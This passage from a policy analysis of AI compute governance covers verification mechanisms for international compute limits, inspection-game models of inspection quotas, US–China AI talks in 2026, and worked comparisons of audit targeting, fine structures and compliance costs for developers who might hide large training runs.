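The last three are the most readily available because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly conclude that physical inspections could begin immediately but most of the other mechanisms need years of development. They remain hopeful because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. A secure processor fitted beside each existing chip might be ready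 sooner than most of the other mechanisms, since they think developers could probably design and test one version in under two years.

Several weak layers of detection can be strong in combination. If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would expose it. For the three that rely on people, the chance would be 66%. But a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews at once, so the true figure for those three could be much lower.

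A state can also turn inspectors away, which a company can rarely do to its own government. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, or as grounds for presuming one. The other side would then have a clear reason to respond, even if it never learned what was in the building.

Because states are hard to punish, some researchers would rather make violations impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide limit that relies on tamper-proof caps in the chips, licences that control their use and quotas on chip production. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready. A state that keeps the chips in its own buildings would also have years to try to defeat the caps. And if chips stop working without a licence, whoever issues the licences can shut down a rival's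 data centres. To prevent such abuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### A fixed number of visits

Treaties usually limit how many inspections each side may carry out. In the basic inspection game, the inspector decides each time whether a visit is worth its cost. Under a quota, a visit today also leaves one fewer for later, and the inspected state can keep track of how many remain. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed this problem in 1962, and a 2002 survey by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir describes his solution and later extensions.

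The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspector visit. The state gains 1 if it violates while the inspector is absent, loses 1 if it violates while the inspector is present, and gets 0 if it complies in both periods. The state sees whether the inspector came in the first period.

| | Inspector visits in the first period | Inspector waits for the second |
|---|---|---|
| State violates in the first period | State loses 1 | State gains 1 |
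| State waits | State gains 1, by violating once the visit is over | State gets 0, because it has to comply |

If the state knew when the inspector would visit, it would violate in the other period, so the inspector has to be unpredictable. Let p be the chance of a visit in the first period. The state's expected gain is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if it violates at once and p if it waits. The two are equal when p = 1/3, which limits the state's expected gain to 1/3.

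The inspector usually waits because its visit deters violations only until it is used. If the inspector can commit to visiting at the first opportunity slightly more than a third of the time, the state does best by waiting and violating only if the visit is already over, which happens about one time in three. If the inspector can't commit, and dislikes a missed violation as much as it values a caught one, the state violates five times in nine. If the penalty for getting caught were four times what the state could gain, a committed inspector would need to visit at the first opportunity only slightly more than one time in six, and would face a violation about that often.

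Dresher's solution covers any number of periods and visits. Over twelve months, with gains and losses again equal, a committed inspector faces about a 55% chance of a violation with three visits and about a 10% chance with seven.

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many on-site inspections to allow. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year on Soviet territory and Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

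The twelve-month example suggests that the gap mattered more than it might seem, though the real inspections would have followed suspicious tremors rather than a monthly choice. But neither number came from a calculation like this one. War on the Rocks describes both as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Better detection technology alone might therefore not settle a similar argument about data centres.

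New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, shows that rivals can agree on a quota of inspections, in this case up to 18 a year for each side. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after they had landed, so the host had little time to hide anything. A large training run is even harder to hide at such short notice because the chips will still be there, although an operator can pause the run and delete files.

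The treaty also shows how mild the penalties between states can be. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but said it would keep to the warhead limits. These steps were easy for Washington to take, but they did not bring the inspections back before the treaty expired in February 2026.

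Compute inspectors may be able to avoid part of the quota problem. A state always knows when inspectors have visited a base, but it may not know when they have examined a sample of records that it has already handed over in hashed form. In the two-period case, if the state could not tell whether the inspector had used its one check, a 50% chance of a check in each period would be enough to make violating no better than complying. But the inspector would have to examine the records without asking the state for the matching data, and current proposals for hashed records require the inspector to ask for it.

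Records that last also let a single late check cover both periods. The inspector would no longer need to randomise, but it might discover the violation only after the model was finished.

### Assurance and secrecy

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply, because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for the rival to exploit in a later war. War on the Rocks cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this to explain why arms control is so rare.

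Verifying compliance can expose a state's secrets, and how much it exposes depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector has to go inside to find out, and may see commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Large AI data centres fall between the two. They are easy to recognise as industrial sites, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking a declared training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and how its leading laboratory works.

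The usual reply is that technology can provide evidence of compliance without revealing secrets. A chip could produce a cryptographic statement that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing how the developer trained the model. Hashing network traffic and restricting the connections between chips also protect the developer's code and data. Baker and colleagues require confidentiality throughout their proposal.

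War on the Rocks accepts that such methods help but argues they can't remove the problem. A series of innocuous totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of when chips are available could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, this data could reveal more, and a rival can keep it until it has better AI to analyse it. Restricting what inspectors receive leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. The article argues that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, it has not been shown that compute monitoring could meet this standard against another state.

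The reply works best for the contents of a training run, such as the code, data and finished model. It works less well for the number of chips and when they are busy, because inspectors need some form of that information to calculate how much compute was used. The checks that states could use now, such as visits and interviews, are the most intrusive, while many of the checks that protect secrets still need development. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to accept more exposure than one that could wait.

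States might accept the exposure more easily under a less ambitious agreement. In the example in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance and let the other side monitor it, with no cap on compute. Each would get warning of the other's progress. This is useful as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a state that did would have no reason to give warning while it was ahead.

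### Are compute limits on the US–China agenda?

Neither China nor the United States mentions compute limits in its published descriptions of the current talks. China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

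On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this requires either country to disclose or limit how much compute it uses.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This is a good example of a promise without verification. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge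 of military AI*.

A shared limit would also face objections in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation". Beijing is more open to international rules but wants the UN as their main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

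The United States is restricting China's compute without an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting advanced chips through foreign data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. Export controls do not depend on truthful reporting by China. But they do not limit American training in return, and they encourage China to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to count. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is still allowed to buy as it tries to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

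## Which mix of tools gives the most compliance for the least burden?

The best mix is probably to aim most audits at developers that own enough chips to break the limit, give the others a smaller chance of an audit, and make fines proportional to the amount of compute a developer hides. With the same number of audits, this burdens honest developers less than auditing everyone equally, and it leaves fewer gaps than auditing only the most likely offenders. An escalation rule helps only if the law keeps fines very low, and none of these tools works on chips that audits never reach. These conclusions come from illustrative calculations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured what developers would gain by cheating or how often audits would be wrong. The figures on administrative burden come from government estimates, a trade association and a think tank.

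### Three audits a year

Suppose a regulator supervises ten developers and has $6 million a year, enough for three audits. As before, an audit catches a hidden run with probability 0.8 and wrongly penalises an honest developer with probability 0.03. A hidden run earns a developer $20 million for each multiple of the limit, so a run at three times the limit earns $60 million, as in the earlier examples. Purchase records show that only five of the ten developers own enough chips to exceed the limit.

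If the regulator draws three names from all ten developers, each has a 30% chance of an audit, and the penalty has to be about $260 million. An honest developer then loses an average of $2.3 million a year to wrongful penalties, or $23 million for all ten. If the regulator draws only from the five with enough chips, their chance of an audit rises to 60% and the penalty can fall to $130 million. Each of the five still loses $2.3 million a year on average, but the other five lose nothing, so the total halves.

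Neither of these fines deters a run of ten times the limit, which is worth $200 million. Changing how the fine scales with the size of the run can deter it without more audits. With random audits, a quadratic fine set at $260 million for a run of three times the limit rises to $2.9 billion for ten times. But it is only $65 million for 1.5 times, which makes small overruns profitable. A proportional fine, set at $87 million multiplied by the ratio of the run's size to the limit, deters all three sizes.

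Graduated fines also reduce the amount honest developers lose to mistaken findings, provided that the mistakes are small. If every mistaken finding alleges a run of 1.5 times the limit, honest developers together lose $12 million a year under the proportional fine and $6 million under the quadratic one. But if every mistaken finding alleged a run of ten times the limit, an honest developer would lose $26 million a year under the quadratic fine. Hiding a run of three times the limit would cost it only about $2 million on average, so developers would have an incentive to cheat.

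As a separate example for escalation, suppose fines are capped at $50 million, too low for either random or targeted audits to deter a $60 million violation. The regulator could instead divide developers into a light group and a strict group, and each year audit 14% of the first and all of the second. It would only warn first offenders, and would release one in five developers from the strict group after a clean audit. At a discount rate of 10%, the five developers with enough chips would hide runs whenever they were in the light group, which is 63% of the time, so there would be about three hidden runs a year instead of five.

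Raising the cap would again work better. At $78 million, yearly audits of three of the five would leave only two hidden runs.

A mixed scheme assigns two audits to the five developers with enough chips and one to the other five, so each developer in the first group has a 40% chance of being audited and each in the second has a 20% chance. With a fine of $65 million for each multiple of the limit, this scheme deters the first group from breaking the limit, whatever the size of the training run. It deters the second group only if they would gain at most half as much from a violation. That is plausible, because they would have to buy or rent chips secretly, and the expense would reduce their gain.

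The table compares the schemes, assuming that mistaken findings allege runs of 1.5 times the limit.

| Scheme | Penalty for 1.5, 3 and 10 times the limit | Who is deterred | Audits per year | Wrongful penalties per year, all honest developers | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits, flat fine | $260 million at every size | All ten, up to three times the limit | 3 | $23 million | Very large runs still pay |
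| Targeted audits, flat fine | $130 million at every size | The five with enough chips, up to three times the limit | 3 | $12 million | Five developers face no audits |
| Random audits, quadratic fine | $65 million, $260 million, $2.9 billion | All ten, for the two larger runs | 3 | $6 million | Small overruns pay, and few companies could pay the largest fine |
| Escalation, fines capped at $50 million | A warning, then $50 million | The five with enough chips, about a third of the time | About 3 | $3 million | About three hidden runs a year |
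| Mixed audits, proportional fine | $98 million, $195 million, $650 million | The five with enough chips at every size, and the others if they would gain half as much | 3 | $9 million | Chips missing from the records |

The escalation rule has the lowest burden partly because it allows so much cheating. Among the schemes that deter the five developers at every size, the mixed scheme costs honest companies less than random audits with a proportional fine, which cost them $12 million. Targeting all three audits and using a proportional fine would cut this to about $6 million, but only by leaving half the industry unaudited.

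### Do other assumptions change the ranking?

Changing the error rates or the gain greatly affects the penalty but not how random and targeted audits rank. The next table uses flat fines and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Penalty, random audits | Penalty, targeted audits | Wrongful penalties per year, random audits | Wrongful penalties per year, targeted audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
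| None | $260 million | $130 million | $23 million | $12 million |
| Detection rate of 0.44 | $488 million | $244 million | $44 million | $22 million |
| Detection rate of 0.1 | $2.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $257 million | $129 million |
| False finding rate of 0.01 | $253 million | $127 million | $8 million | $4 million |
| False finding rate of 0.1 | $286 million | $143 million | $86 million | $43 million |
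| Gain of $500 million | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $195 million | $97 million |

Targeting halves the penalty needed for deterrence regardless of the other numbers, because it doubles the chance of an audit. Escalation is much more sensitive to those numbers. Under the $50 million cap, it deters no one if the detection rate is 0.44 or the gain is $500 million, whatever the audit rates for the two groups.

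Accuracy seems to matter more than the choice between random and targeted audits. Cutting the false finding rate from 3% to 1% saves honest developers almost $16 million a year under random audits, which is more than targeting saves them. A second team that could achieve this by rechecking each case would be worth having even if it added $1 million to the cost of every audit.

With random audits and the original figures, the penalty has to be at least 4.3 times the gain. Das and colleagues mention a similar existing penalty in China, which fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover from the illegal sale. A penalty of ten times the gain would still be enough at a detection rate of 0.44, where the minimum is 8.1 times, but not at a rate of 0.1, where the minimum is 48 times. A legislature could set the penalty in law as a multiple of the gain instead of a fixed sum, but the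 regulator would then have to prove what the hidden model was worth.

Targeted audits save honest developers $12 million a year compared with random audits, but the case for them depends on the chip records. Suppose a hidden training run would cause $100 million of harm. If each of the five unaudited developers had more than a 2.3% chance a year of finding enough chips to hide a run, the expected harm would exceed the saving.

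But random audits might not prevent that harm either. The five developers could break the limit only with chips missing from the purchase records, and an audit is much less likely to find a training run on those chips. Rented chips are the exception, because an auditor can compare a company's cloud bills with its declared work. That check is the best reason for giving every developer some chance of an audit.

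### When half the violations are out of reach

Suppose half the developers that want to cheat have undeclared chips that no audit reaches. Those developers lose nothing by hiding a run, however large the fine, so all the schemes fail against them.

The regulator should estimate the detection rate separately for each kind of hardware. If it averaged the rate over both kinds, it would get 0.4, and the deterrence formula would raise the fine for random audits from $260 million to $541 million. Wrongful penalties would rise from $23 million to $49 million a year, but the higher fine would deter nobody else, because the original fine already deterred everyone using declared chips.

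The regulator would do better to give up one audit and spend the $2 million on a whistleblower programme. With two random audits a year, the penalty has to rise to $390 million to deter cheating on declared chips. At that penalty, a 15% chance that a tip leads to a sanction would also deter a $60 million training run on undeclared chips. It is unknown whether $2 million is enough to create a 15% chance, but the programme is still a better use of the money than a third audit, which would do nothing to deter training on undeclared chips.

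### What compliance costs developers

Filling in reports is probably the smallest burden. In its proposal to collect quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024), the US Commerce Department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents together. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. In its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, divided the hours among 15 companies. It called the result, 333 hours each, a vast underestimate but gave no figure of its own.

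At an assumed $200 an hour, 333 hours cost about $67,000. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be well below the $2.3 million a year that an honest developer loses to wrongful penalties under random audits. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden should therefore focus more on avoiding wrongful penalties than on shortening its forms.

The deadlines might be harder to meet than you would expect from the hours of work involved. Under the proposal, a company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. After its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report. CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, and a list of activities that companies need not report. The list is a good idea, since it would also settle some counting disputes. Less frequent reports would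 suit a transparency law better than a hard limit, because a developer could start and finish a four-month training run between two half-yearly reports.

The burden was also light because the proposal asked companies to prove little. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison for those responsible. The maximum fine is 1/26,000 of the penalty that random audits need in the example, though the threat of prison might influence a manager. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order behind the proposal showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, but adds that nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to cheat.

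Testing and documentation cost more than reporting. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a think tank, estimated the cost of complying with a strict draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Its figures for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP come to about €980,000:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Tests by the developer's own staff | €483,000 |
| Tests by outsiders | €138,000 |
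| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 |

This is 0.42% of what the think tank expected the developer to invest in the model. The share falls to 0.07% for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP and rises to 1.34% for one of 10²⁴. The Future Society used generous assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, but it was also arguing for stricter rules. Its percentages also depend on counting the full price of the chips as part of the investment. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of only $7 million for the compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and €980,000 is around 15% of that. The true share is probably between 0.42% and 15%, since a developer also pays staff but can use its chips for many models.

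The European Commission's older figures are even less comparable because they cover an average AI product, which is far smaller than a general-purpose model. A study for the Commission put the cost of complying with its original AI proposal at about €30,000 a year for such a product, or 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance. Still, the estimate shows how a modest fixed cost can be a heavy burden for a small developer.

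*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what developers spend, because only a few well-funded companies do frontier training runs, and each does only one or two a year. This argument is convincing for a threshold that catches only those companies, but weaker for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which could soon cover hundreds of models.

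Interruptions could cost more than all the paperwork. If an investigator paused 10,000 chips for ten days, the developer would lose 2.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $4.8 million, more than twice what the regulator spends on the audit. Technical restrictions also have costs beyond paperwork. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that well-chosen limits on the connections between chips would barely affect models that answer in text. But the limits might require blocking image generation, which moves much more data, and that would be expensive.

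### What the regulator pays

The comparison assumes that an audit costs $2 million, and its results are sensitive to that figure. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation costs about €101,000 to €410,000, depending on the size of the model. The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat cost about $900 each. A compute audit is likely to cost far more than those, but if it cost $500,000, the $6 million budget would pay for 12. The regulator could then audit all ten developers every year, and the penalty could fall from $260 million to $78 million.

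Staff are probably the main expense. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for new supervisory tasks, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. The tasks include examining documents, datasets and source code, handling serious incidents and imposing penalties. They concern AI systems rather than training compute, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the staff needed to enforce compute limits. At an assumed €120,000 each, 53 people would cost €6.4 million a year, about the same as the example's audit budget.

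A regulator can shift some of the work to cloud companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total compute twice a year and check it against the chip-hours they billed. This would make audits more informative at little public expense, because the companies already keep billing records. But they would have to calculate the total for every customer the rule covers and share information about customers that use several providers.

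### Exposed trade secrets

Some developers may care more about secrecy than about either kind of cost. The Commerce Department's questions would have covered much more than compute, including who has a model's parameters, how the company protects them and how the model performed in safety tests. Companies would have told the department about their training plans by email. The department promised to keep the answers confidential, but CCIA asked for a more secure way to submit them, limits on how much data the government collects, and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

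European developers may have to reveal even more, including their source code. A draft procedure from March 2026 describes how officials would request it, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Officials may need the code to judge whether a model is safe, but auditors checking compute have little use for it.

The tools differ in how much they expose developers' records. Raising the fine exposes no records. In the example, random audits reach each developer about once every three years, while targeted audits reach each of the five about once every 20 months. An escalation rule opens the records of every developer in the strict group every year.

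The risk is hard to estimate but could be large. If an audit had a 1% chance of leaking a secret worth $500 million, the expected loss would be $5 million, again more than the audit costs. The regulator can reduce this loss without doing fewer audits if it collects only totals from everyone and examines detailed records on the developer's premises. It should also keep compute audits separate from safety evaluations, so that an inspector who only needs to add up chip-hours doesn't see how the model works.

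### Tools that undercut each other

In Das and colleagues' model, a larger penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the auditor worse off. But in that model, honest people are never punished as a result of an audit, and nobody can confess. Severe fines can do harm when a regulator also wants confessions.

With a 30% chance of an audit and a detection rate of 0.8, a developer that has hidden a run will confess only if the reduced fine is at most 24% of the full fine, so the regulator has to offer a discount of at least 76%. If the regulator audits only 6.5% of developers and relies on a fine of $1.2 billion, the discount has to be about 95%. A law that halves the fine for confessing would get no confessions in either case. Relying on rarer audits and harsher fines therefore requires a larger discount, and legislators who have just voted for a huge fine may not want to waive nearly all of it.

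Another problem with the mixed scheme is that developers can work out how likely they are to be audited, because the regulator has to offer each group a different penalty for confessing. Developers with a 40% chance of an audit will confess if the penalty is at most 32% of the full fine, but those with a 20% chance will confess only if it is at most 16%. If the regulator offered everyone the lower penalty, a developer with enough chips could hide a $60 million run, confess and pay $31 million. Revealing the chance of an audit may be acceptable when the groups depend on chip ownership, which a developer can't easily change, but it would be a mistake if they depended on signs that a developer could avoid showing.

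Escalation and confession also conflict. In the capped example, a developer gains about $150 million by staying in the light group instead of moving to the strict one, and its chance of being caught in any year is only 11%. If confessing moved it to the strict group, it would stay silent even if the regulator waived the fine. But letting developers that confess remain in the light group would give them no reason to stop hiding runs. A better compromise is to forgive the first confession and count later ones as violations.

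Other tools combine well. A tip can justify an audit of a company that had looked harmless, and a proportional fine works with any method of choosing whom to audit. Investigating in steps is compatible with all of these tools and lowers the rate of false findings.
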